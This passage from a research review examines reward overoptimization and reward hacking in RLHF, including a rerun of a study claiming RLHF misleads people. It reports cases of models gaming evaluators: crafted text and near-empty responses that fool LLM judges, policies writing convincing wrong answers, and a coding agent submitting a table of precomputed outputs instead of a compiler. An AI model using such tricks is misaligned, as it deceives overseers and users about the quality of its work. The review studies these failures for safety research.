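where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two are the policies optimized against the proxy and against the gold model itself. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse.

On the RewardBench prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still led to policies of quite different quality. The setting probably favored accuracy, because the ten reward models differed only in label noise, while public reward models also differ in their base models and data.

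The paper also derives what to expect if regressional Goodhart were the only problem. Accuracy then determines the share of an apparent gain that is real. The paper solves the relation numerically, but it has a closed form. For accuracy $a$ on random pairs, the real share is

$$\sin^2\big(180^\circ \times (a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

An evaluator accuracy of 70% implies that 35% of the gain is real, 80% implies 65%, and 90% implies 90%. Under this relationship, evaluators with equal accuracy would always produce equal losses, and quality would never fall.

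Some of the measured results did not fit this curve. Best-of-n caused almost no decline in the gold score when the gold model was the one trained on clean labels, but the score fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the gold model was one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Since the proxies came from the same ten reward models in both cases, the choice of gold model alone can decide whether an experiment shows overoptimization.

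Accuracy can mislead because it averages over pairs that may not matter for optimization. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted PPO results when measured on pairs of a high-ranking and a middling response, and best-of-n results when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further toward high-ranking responses, so errors on those responses do more damage. Wolf and colleagues similarly argue that average scores hide disagreements between proxy and gold models on high-reward outputs.

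Accuracy also doesn't measure how a reward model scores answers of equal quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models often give such answers different scores. Reinforcement learning optimizes differences between scores, so it can push a policy toward one of two equally good answers.

### Predicting overoptimization in mathematics and chat

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kind of test set would reveal that a reward model is easy to overoptimize. They used 14 public reward models to choose among up to 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of high-school mathematics problems. They then fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the proxy reward, $g$, and to true quality, $f$, and measured the gap as

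$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the end of the measured range. A $\gamma$ of zero means that the proxy tracked true quality throughout. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each test design explained ($r^2$) for two policies, with the answer key as true quality.

| Correct solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | Mistral-based policy | Llama policy |
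|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, which predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, since people tend to skip steps. A reward model could therefore distinguish the human solutions from GPT-4's by length or style without checking the mathematics. Adding concise and detailed versions of the same answer helped much less than adding answers from other models.

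The benchmark designs that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 with $\gamma$ but 0.74 with PPO performance, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO performance. Kim and colleagues interpret this as another instance of Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark only to match $\gamma$. However, each PPO experiment used ten or fewer reward models, so the difference may not be meaningful.

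Kim and colleagues did not test open-ended chat, so the paper does not show whether these findings hold there. They chose mathematics because its answers are objectively right or wrong, and later added code and safety. Their design beat the existing benchmarks on code. On safety, its rank correlation with policy performance was above 0.6 but $r^2$ was not significant, which they attribute to inconsistent scoring by the LLM judge that measured performance. Chat would raise the same problem, because a weak correlation could come from either the benchmark or the evaluator.

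Wen, Lou and colleagues did compare the two tasks, but their result was less clear. Under best-of-n, accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.61 on mathematics prompts and 0.53 on chat prompts. Under PPO, the order reversed, with correlations of 0.15 for mathematics and 0.35 for chat. The uncertainties are about 0.05 to 0.1, and even in mathematics the researchers used a reward model as a proxy for true quality. They suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

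Newer benchmarks also include more than two answers per prompt. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the main task in RewardBench 2 is to pick the best of four answers, and the correctness part of Frick and colleagues' PPE benchmark has 32 answers per prompt. But when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, they observed that progress in evaluation had not brought equal gains in how well reward models work in later use.

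### Weaknesses that differ between domains

A single average can also hide which flaws a reward model misses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one, in 13 subcategories. The 784 professional pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw, and law students reviewed the pairs. The hacked answers are on average 1% longer than the good ones. The other 419 pairs are general instructions from an existing benchmark.

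In one professional pair, a tenant who withheld rent over mold and poor heating faces eviction. The hacked answer closely resembles the good one but cites a court case that does not exist.

The table gives the share of test pairs in which four of the eight reward models scored the good response higher. (The first two columns combine the paper's category results.)

| Reward model | All professional | All general | Misleading legal authority | Off-topic answers | Caveats removed |
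|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3B | 66% | 85% | 55% | 89% | 21% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 81% | 58% | 84% | 47% | 57% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 80% | 89% | 72% | 92% | 63% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 83% | 77% | 84% | 67% | 77% |

GRM and RM-Mistral have similar overall results (74% and 71%), but GRM is much better on the general pairs and RM-Mistral on the professional ones. Skywork and RM-Mistral are practically tied on the professional pairs and 30 points apart on the general ones. A test on general chat could easily mislead someone choosing a reward model for legal questions.

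The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the domain, because the professional and general pairs also contain different flaws. Invented citations appear only in the professional pairs, and answers to a different question only in the general ones. Liu and colleagues also didn't train policies against these reward models. A policy could exploit a preference for answers without caveats, but the benchmark can't show how quickly it would find that weakness.

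Some evidence suggests that such weaknesses affect training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces a case of overoptimization to a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made reward models more robust to changes in the wording or form of their inputs. When these reward models were used for alignment, the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs obtained using an ordinarily trained reward model.

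### Exploits that work on LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no preference data for a new task, so it is a popular evaluator for chat. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists two of its known biases. The judge may favor text from the same model, and the order in which it sees two answers can affect its choice.

An LLM judge can also fail on outputs that wouldn't fool a person. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", which returns the same crafted text whatever the instruction. The text achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so correcting for length did not prevent this attack. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other chat benchmarks. The researchers crafted the text without using the benchmarks' own instructions. However, they were deliberately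 looking for text that would fool the judge, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

Responses with almost no content can fool judges on reasoning tasks, even when the judge sees the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tried ten such responses, including a colon and "Thought process:", on five reasoning benchmarks. Judges accepted some of them as correct up to 80% of the time. Affected models included GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, as well as models built specifically to verify answers. A policy could plausibly produce such short phrases by chance during training. The researchers also trained judges that resisted these attacks, but their results don't rule out other exploits. A benchmark with an answer key can therefore still give wrong verdicts if the program or model that compares answers with the key is unreliable.

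In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) observed exploits that developed during training. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-3B, was trained to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model compared each prediction with the real reply and scored it from 0 to 1, separately for similar meaning and for completeness.

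The judge's total score rose to about 1.4 for a policy that answered directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Two human annotators then compared 100 predictions from each policy with the real replies, without knowing which was which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5%, but neither judge-trained policy won any comparisons. The probability that the policies gave to the real replies also fell, especially for the policy that reasoned first, which had the highest judge score. Training directly on the real replies raised the win rate in the human comparison to 47%.

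The trained policies wrote long monologues, repeated earlier turns word for word, asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these hacks but led to others. Gandhi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that all of the hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. They had not trained against Claude because of the cost, so it may have weaknesses of its own that these policies were never trained to exploit.

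In a check on 100 samples before training, the Qwen judge's scores for meaning and completeness correlated above 0.5 with Claude's, and Claude's correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. Such a check covers ordinary outputs, so it can't show whether the agreement will hold after optimization. A check on the optimized outputs would be more informative.

### What human raters overlook

People would reject a null answer immediately, but they have trouble with errors that take work to verify. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, and another rated the outputs' overall quality from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations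 of the source text had much smaller effects.

Asking annotators directly about errors did not fully solve the problem. They marked more factual errors in outputs that responded to a different prompt, even though the mismatch shouldn't affect whether the statements are true. A poor overall impression apparently influenced their other answers.

Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone by instructing models to respond either cautiously or authoritatively. They checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, especially in assertive outputs. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

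Assertiveness had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality ratings. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that tone alone raised the ratings. When their answers were rated equally good, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model trained on preference scores by another method. The two models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

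These biases matter most where a reader can't quickly check a claim, such as in how-to answers or a summary of a long article. They should matter less for tone or formatting, where the rater's impression is close to what the designers want to know. The rating procedure matters too. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, notes that annotators who see a text by itself may overrate it because they fail to consider better alternatives. Short time limits, such as those in the QuALITY and APPS experiments, give raters even less chance to check.

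### Why a related evaluator understates hacking

If an evaluator shares the proxy's errors, it gives credit for some of the hacking. Let the proxy reward be $X + Z_1$ and the evaluator's score $X + Z_2$, where $X$ is true quality and the errors $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent of it. Assume again that everything is normally distributed. When selection raises the proxy reward by one point, true quality rises by the same fraction as in regressional Goodhart, while the evaluator's score rises on average by

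$$ \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Cov}(Z_1,Z_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z_1)}.$$

Suppose all three variances are 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.6. When the proxy score rises by 1 point, true quality rises by 0.5 points and the evaluator's score by 0.8. Researchers would conclude that a fifth of the gain was not real, when the true share is half. If the errors were unrelated, the evaluator's score would rise by the correct 0.5 on average, however noisy its individual scores were. If the evaluator were identical to the proxy, researchers would find no hacking at all.

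A second evaluator is better at exposing reward hacking when its errors are less correlated with the first's. Correlation between their scores is a poor guide to this, because two evaluators can agree closely either by both tracking quality or by both rewarding confident padding. A quarter of the best-of-n gain on TL;DR disappeared under reward models from other pretraining runs, but this probably underestimates the hacking, since all those reward models learned from the same preference data.

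Human raters are not fully independent evaluators either. If labelers trust assertive answers, the reward model can learn to favor them, and new raters with the same bias will approve of the result. The low scores that reward models give to answers with proper caveats on RewardHackBench are consistent with this, although they don't show where the models acquired the preference. A stronger LLM judge may share the bias if its training relied on similar preferences.

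An answer key or test suite doesn't depend on human taste, so it is a good check on a policy trained for approval. It is no longer a good check when it also supplies the reward. A coding policy that has learned to pass weak tests will pass them again at evaluation, and only additional tests or a close reading of its programs can show whether they are correct.

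## What replications found

Published results can depend on details of the code as well as on the task and the evaluator, and rerunning an experiment on the same data can reveal this. Huang and colleagues reran OpenAI's TL;DR experiments in 2024 and got broadly the same results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the study by Wen and colleagues. The reward hacking disappeared once they changed the setup and let the models see the whole text. Both reruns stay closer to the originals than the two ensemble studies of 2023, which tested one idea on different data.

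### TL;DR summaries with open models

Huang and colleagues write that outsiders had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF results on general instructions because small implementation details affect training, runs take a long time, and some outputs, such as 800 lines of code, are hard to evaluate. They chose summarization because summaries are short and a bad one usually has a recognizable fault, such as an invented fact or a missing main point. Short texts also make training cheaper. These features also make hacking comparatively easy to notice, so a successful reproduction on TL;DR provides little evidence about tasks where errors are well hidden.

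They used the posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, but trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran every stage with four random seeds and used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each stage. They used GPT-3.5 instead of human labelers for evaluation.

The paper documents more than 20 implementation details. Two of them affect what the models can read and when a summary ends:

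- **Truncation.** The policy sees at most 512 tokens of input. If a post is too long, the code removes its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence, which in one example shortens the input from 519 tokens to 449.
- **The end-of-text marker.** The reward model produces a number at every token, but training gives meaning only to the number at the marker that ends the text. The numbers at earlier tokens are almost always negative. A summary without an end marker therefore has no defined reward, and the code gives it a fixed reward of −1.

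The second detail also limits one kind of reward hacking, because the policy loses reward if it doesn't finish within 53 tokens. A reproduction that left out this rule could easily produce much longer summaries from the same data and reward model.

OpenAI's main results held up. Larger models did better at every stage, and GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger policies also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. The table shows how the reward models improved with size. The news pairs come from CNN and the Daily Mail, which were not in the reward models' training data.

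| Size of reward model | Accuracy on TL;DR pairs | Accuracy on news pairs | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

On average, the reward models were nearly as accurate on news as on Reddit posts, which is encouraging for transfer between two kinds of summary. But accuracy varied a lot between batches. The smallest model scored 50.8% on one batch of TL;DR comparisons, which is about chance, and 77.1% on another.

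Policies trained with PPO beat the supervised models at every summary length, as they had in OpenAI's experiments. Their win rate also rose with length, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3.5 rated longer summaries higher because of their length or because they were better. An optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, although summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it. A technical option unrelated to anyone's preferences can therefore change the main result.

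### Failed runs with the smallest model

Huang and colleagues also published the runs that went wrong. Two of the four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that, so the runs were successful by the measure that PPO maximizes. However, GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

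This result replicates overoptimization on TL;DR with different models, new code and a different evaluator. It also shows that the outcome depended on the random seed, even with the same data and settings. Someone who trained only one policy of this size might have reported severe reward hacking or none at all.

The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, so a poor proxy is a plausible cause, but that doesn't explain why only two runs failed. Rafailov and colleagues also saw a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimize almost immediately on these data with DPO, so small models may be especially prone to overoptimization.

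The Pythia policies broke down well before the KL divergence of about 250 nats at which OpenAI's policy wrote garbled summaries, so the point of breakdown must depend on more than the task. However, Huang and colleagues did not plot quality against optimization or have people rate the summaries. Their evidence about overoptimization, which they observed only because some runs failed, is therefore much less systematic than their evidence for the gains from RLHF.

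### The evidence that RLHF misleads people

Wen and colleagues asked whether RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing to people even when nobody intends it. Earlier studies had prompted models to deceive, trained them on malicious examples or used rewards designed to be hacked. Wen and colleagues said their own training followed standard practice, and the later dispute is mostly about that claim.

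For QuALITY, they trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, and the general one on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For APPS, they trained DeepSeek-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, and rewarded programs that passed a problem's two simplest tests.

The human study took 150 hours. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the QuALITY answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Each group evaluated outputs from both the supervised model and the RLHF policy for 250 questions, without knowing which was which. The QuALITY evaluators had three minutes and could read the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own tests. All evaluators stated their confidence that the output was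 correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. They were paid more for correct judgments.

| Setup | Change in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

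The last column gives the false positive rate, calculated on questions that both models got wrong. It rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. Correctness barely changed. The approval and error figures together imply that nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong outputs.

The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. The students didn't put in less effort either, as they spent slightly longer on the RLHF policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

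On QuALITY, both models invented evidence, but the supervised model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The RLHF policy's arguments were more consistent. On APPS, the RLHF policy's wrong programs had more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied on tests. In one case, the supervised model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was clearly organized and its error was easy to find. The RLHF policy's program passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluator thought of.

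Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward came from the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. They took this as evidence that their training code worked and that the imperfect rewards had caused the misleading outputs. They separately tested a detector that had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own policy's wrong programs.

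Other researchers have relied on these findings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about how small changes in a reward can cause large changes in a policy, presents the QuALITY result with the general reward model as compelling support, contrasting the 9.4-point gain in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) called the study the closest prior result to its own. Its plan for interpreting a negative result, set in advance, was based on the detector's failure.

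### Stories that were too short to answer from

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the study, and started by rerunning the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model, using the published code. The proxy reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The supervised model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A policy like that will be right about half the time on two-option questions, however well it argues.

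Chandna and colleagues then looked for the cause in the code and found that neither model had the information it needed:

- The code cut the input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the answer. For 86–88% of the examples, it was not.
- The reward model received the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but no part of the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the story.

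The first problem put a low ceiling on honest improvement. If a policy answers the 12–14% of questions that the shortened text settles and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is only 56–57%. The original policy started at about 52%. (It might do a little better by guessing from the wording of the options.)

Chandna and colleagues' claim that the original paper never mentions these choices is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the appendix also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs and doesn't mention that the code shortened it, so readers could hardly have guessed how few questions were answerable.

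In the corrected experiment, the replicators gave the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a newer policy, Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama 2 can't read more than 4,096 tokens. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy had answered first and then justified its choice.

| Experiment | Policy | Access to the story | Accuracy | Does accuracy fall as the proxy reward rises? |
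|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | Policy: a small part; reward model: none | about 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Corrected | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Both: all of it | 49% → 72% | No |
| Shortened again | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Policy: a small part; reward model: none | Little better than chance | No |

In the corrected experiment, the proxy reward and accuracy rose together, and the policy no longer favored one letter. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. Accuracy started at 36%, which is worse than guessing, and more responses were cut off before reaching an answer early in training. But format alone can't explain the final accuracy of 72%, because a policy that always answered but only guessed would get about 50%.

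### How much of the original finding survives

In the last row of the table, where the original restrictions were restored, accuracy dropped to near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent it. Chandna and colleagues did not test these two changes separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, since it depends on an older model or on particular prompts.

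The new prompts may matter more than they seem to. They describe a checker that marks quotations as verified if they match the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust any others. If the checker was also active in the run with shortened stories, an invented quotation would have lowered the policy's reward even though the reward model couldn't see the story. That would remove one of the main tricks Wen and colleagues observed.

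Chandna and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the proxy reward rose, whereas Wen and colleagues' central claim was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy with accuracy near chance and increasingly persuasive arguments would fit that claim but not count as hacking in the rerun. Only human evaluators could have settled whether the newer policy's arguments were misleading, and the rerun had none.

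According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that the reward model's flaws were an intrinsic part of the design. The restricted inputs were meant to imitate people who don't have time to check every claim against a long text. The lead author also cited an earlier study of debate in which the human judges had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, including a tool for verifying quotations.

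The reply is a reasonable defense of the experiment but a weaker defense of the claim that its training was standard. A reward model without the story has less information than a hurried reader, and the study's own evaluators could consult the passage for three minutes. Imitating hurried readers also doesn't explain why the policy should be given so little of the story. A developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would normally fix the data. The QuALITY result is better described as showing what RLHF can do when neither the policy nor the reward model can determine which answer is right.

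The rerun covers only one of the three setups, the one with the general reward model. Each run needed eight A100 GPUs for about three days, and the researchers could run only one at a time. They argue that the task-specific reward model should have the same problem, but they did not test it. This seems likely, since that model never saw the stories either. They also accept that, in general, training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems optimized for user feedback.

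For APPS, the replicators inspected the code but did not repeat the training. The prompt limit of 384 tokens cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and programs were also limited to 384 tokens. The replicators suggest this may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. But most problem descriptions were intact, and the replicators would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

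The control experiment also supports the APPS result. When the reward used the full set of tests, the model wrote more correct programs and evaluators judged them more accurately. If that run had the same length limits, truncation alone does not make programs misleading, and the weak two-test reward is the more likely cause. The APPS result is therefore the stronger part of the original study, although it comes from only ten evaluators and the rise in their error rates had a p-value of 0.049.

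### Whether the task can be solved

The dispute points to a confounder that could affect many comparisons between tasks, namely whether the input contains the information needed to answer well. This affects how much of a policy's gain in reward comes from giving better answers and how much comes from making its answers look better.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose a two-option question earns $a$ points for a correct answer and $b$ points for a persuasive argument. The policy's input settles a share $s$ of the questions, and the policy guesses on the rest. Learning to read carefully raises its accuracy from $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $s + \tfrac{1-s}{2}$, so the gains available from reading and from persuasion are

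$$\frac{a\,s}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad b.$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ (invented numbers), the reward model weights correctness five times as heavily as persuasion. With the full story, $s = 1$ and careful reading is worth 0.5 points, more than twice as much as persuasion. With the shortened story, $s$ is about 0.13 and careful reading is worth 0.065 points. Persuasion then accounts for three quarters of the available gain, although the reward model's weights haven't changed. The problem is worse when the reward model has no access to the story, because $a$ is then close to zero and careful reading earns almost nothing for any value of $s$.

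Chandna and colleagues changed $s$ and $a$ together by giving the story to both models. By this reasoning, giving it only to the policy would not have helped much. Nobody has run that experiment, but it would be useful because a well-informed policy with a poorly informed evaluator is probably more common in practice.

A policy may also be unable to solve a problem even when it has all the information. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this with Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, each of which contained a hidden solution and a bug that the model could exploit. The researchers made the games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most of the five models and most games, the hack rate rose with every step. The researchers ran only ten games for each combination of model, game and difficulty, so the individual rates are rough. But the design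 is good because the opportunity to cheat existed at every difficulty level.

Evidence from training supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how cheating emerges when a program supplies the reward, two models began to cheat when their true performance stopped improving, and two others when it dropped. The first two may have started cheating because they could no longer improve honestly, but in the other two, the cheating itself could have caused the drop.

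Harder tasks do not always produce more hacking. The same study found lower hack rates on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval ones, which it attributes to hacks also being harder to carry out on harder problems. Difficulty can therefore reduce both the gain from solving a problem honestly and the gain from cheating, and comparisons of easy and hard tasks need to consider both.

In the QuALITY setup, the policy had to pick an option and defend it, so it was not rewarded for admitting that a question was unanswerable. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer unanswerable math problems with unjustified confidence. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, the models learned to recognize them, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. At 50%, performance on answerable problems could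 suffer. An option to abstain might similarly have reduced bluffing about the shortened stories.

Before training, researchers can check whether a task is solvable by giving a strong model exactly the input that the policy will receive. GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the QuALITY questions correctly from the full stories, so the questions themselves were answerable. TL;DR should do well on the solvability check, because the code keeps up to 512 tokens of each post. Researchers can also check whether the reward model scores correct outputs above incorrect ones. WebGPT may do badly on this check, since the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on it was only modestly better than guessing.

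## Hack rates on coding and agent benchmarks

When the proxy reward comes from a set of tests instead of a reward model, hacks are separate acts, such as editing a test or copying a solution left in a folder. Researchers therefore usually report a hack rate, whereas studies of chat plot a curve.

Most of these studies test released models without training them further. Developers have already optimized the models, on tasks they seldom disclose, so each hack rate is measured at a single, unknown level of optimization. It can't show whether more training would raise or lower the rate.

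### What goes into a hack rate

A measured hack rate depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Ignoring false alarms, it is roughly

$$P(\text{opening exists}) \times P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{used}) \times P(\text{detected}),$$

where each probability is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose every task on benchmark A has an opening, and a model finds 40% of them, uses half of those and never escapes detection. Its hack rate is 20%. On benchmark B, a quarter of the tasks have an opening, the model finds 80% of them and always uses them, but the detector misses half. Its hack rate is 10%, although it was twice as willing to cheat.

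The first factor alone varies widely. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks. Three frontier models were told to look for exploits but could not see the code that checked their work. They found at least one exploit in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks (53%) in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

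For both chat and code, researchers can check whether the proxy reward rises without a matching rise in true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the proxy gap as $g = \hat J - J$, where $\hat J$ is performance on the proxy and $J$ is true performance on the same scale. With tests, both can be pass rates, so a gap of 20 percentage points has a clear meaning, unlike a gap between two reward models' scores. But the paper warns against comparing gaps across unrelated benchmarks without calibration, and suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown from its starting value. It is easier to compare chat and code on the effect of a change within one study, such as a new prompt or a better-protected test file, than on the level of hacking.

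### The same agents on GPU kernels and on heuristic algorithms

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest contrast between two tasks within one study, in an appendix that reprints an earlier paper by the same researchers. They ran the same optimization agent on 43 GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) from Kernel-Bench and on 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. Over 100 steps, the agent proposed changes to the code, saw a public score and kept the most promising versions. The researchers then computed a private score.

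A run counted as a hack if its public score improved and its private score did not. For a kernel, the public score was its speed in isolation, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. For ALE-Bench, the public score came from a limited set of test instances, and the private score came from the full suite.

| Model | Hack rate on Kernel-Bench | Hack rate on ALE-Bench |
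|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |

All three models had higher hack rates on Kernel-Bench than on ALE-Bench, but the counting rule probably explains part of the difference. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent honestly makes it twice as fast, the whole model trains only about 1% faster, which measurement noise could easily hide. If it did, the run would count as a hack, just like one in which the agent disabled the gradients. On ALE-Bench, the private suite contains more instances of the same problem, so an honest gain is more likely to show up there too. The difference in rates may therefore reflect how each benchmark's two scores are related as much as how the agents behaved.

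The study also includes something close to an optimization curve. On Kernel-Bench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. As with the diverging reward models in chat, a growing gap is weaker evidence than a fall in true quality.

Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy they call retrospection, in which the model reviews its own history for signs of hacking whenever the public score improves. This lowered the average hack rate on Kernel-Bench from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%. Other versions triggered the review at random after a step. On Kernel-Bench, a 15% chance of review helped about as much as reviewing after each improvement, while 10% and 20% chances did not help, so some of the benefit may be noise.

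SpecBench has 30 tasks in which agents build whole programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, the hidden tests combine features, and Zhao and colleagues call the difference in pass rates the reward hacking gap. In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to write a C compiler but submitted a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

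Most gaps had more ordinary causes. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features did not work together, which Zhao and colleagues say was not deliberate hacking. They also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Nobody had optimized it against SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates measures incomplete work as well as hacking.

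### Shortcuts on tasks that have an honest solution

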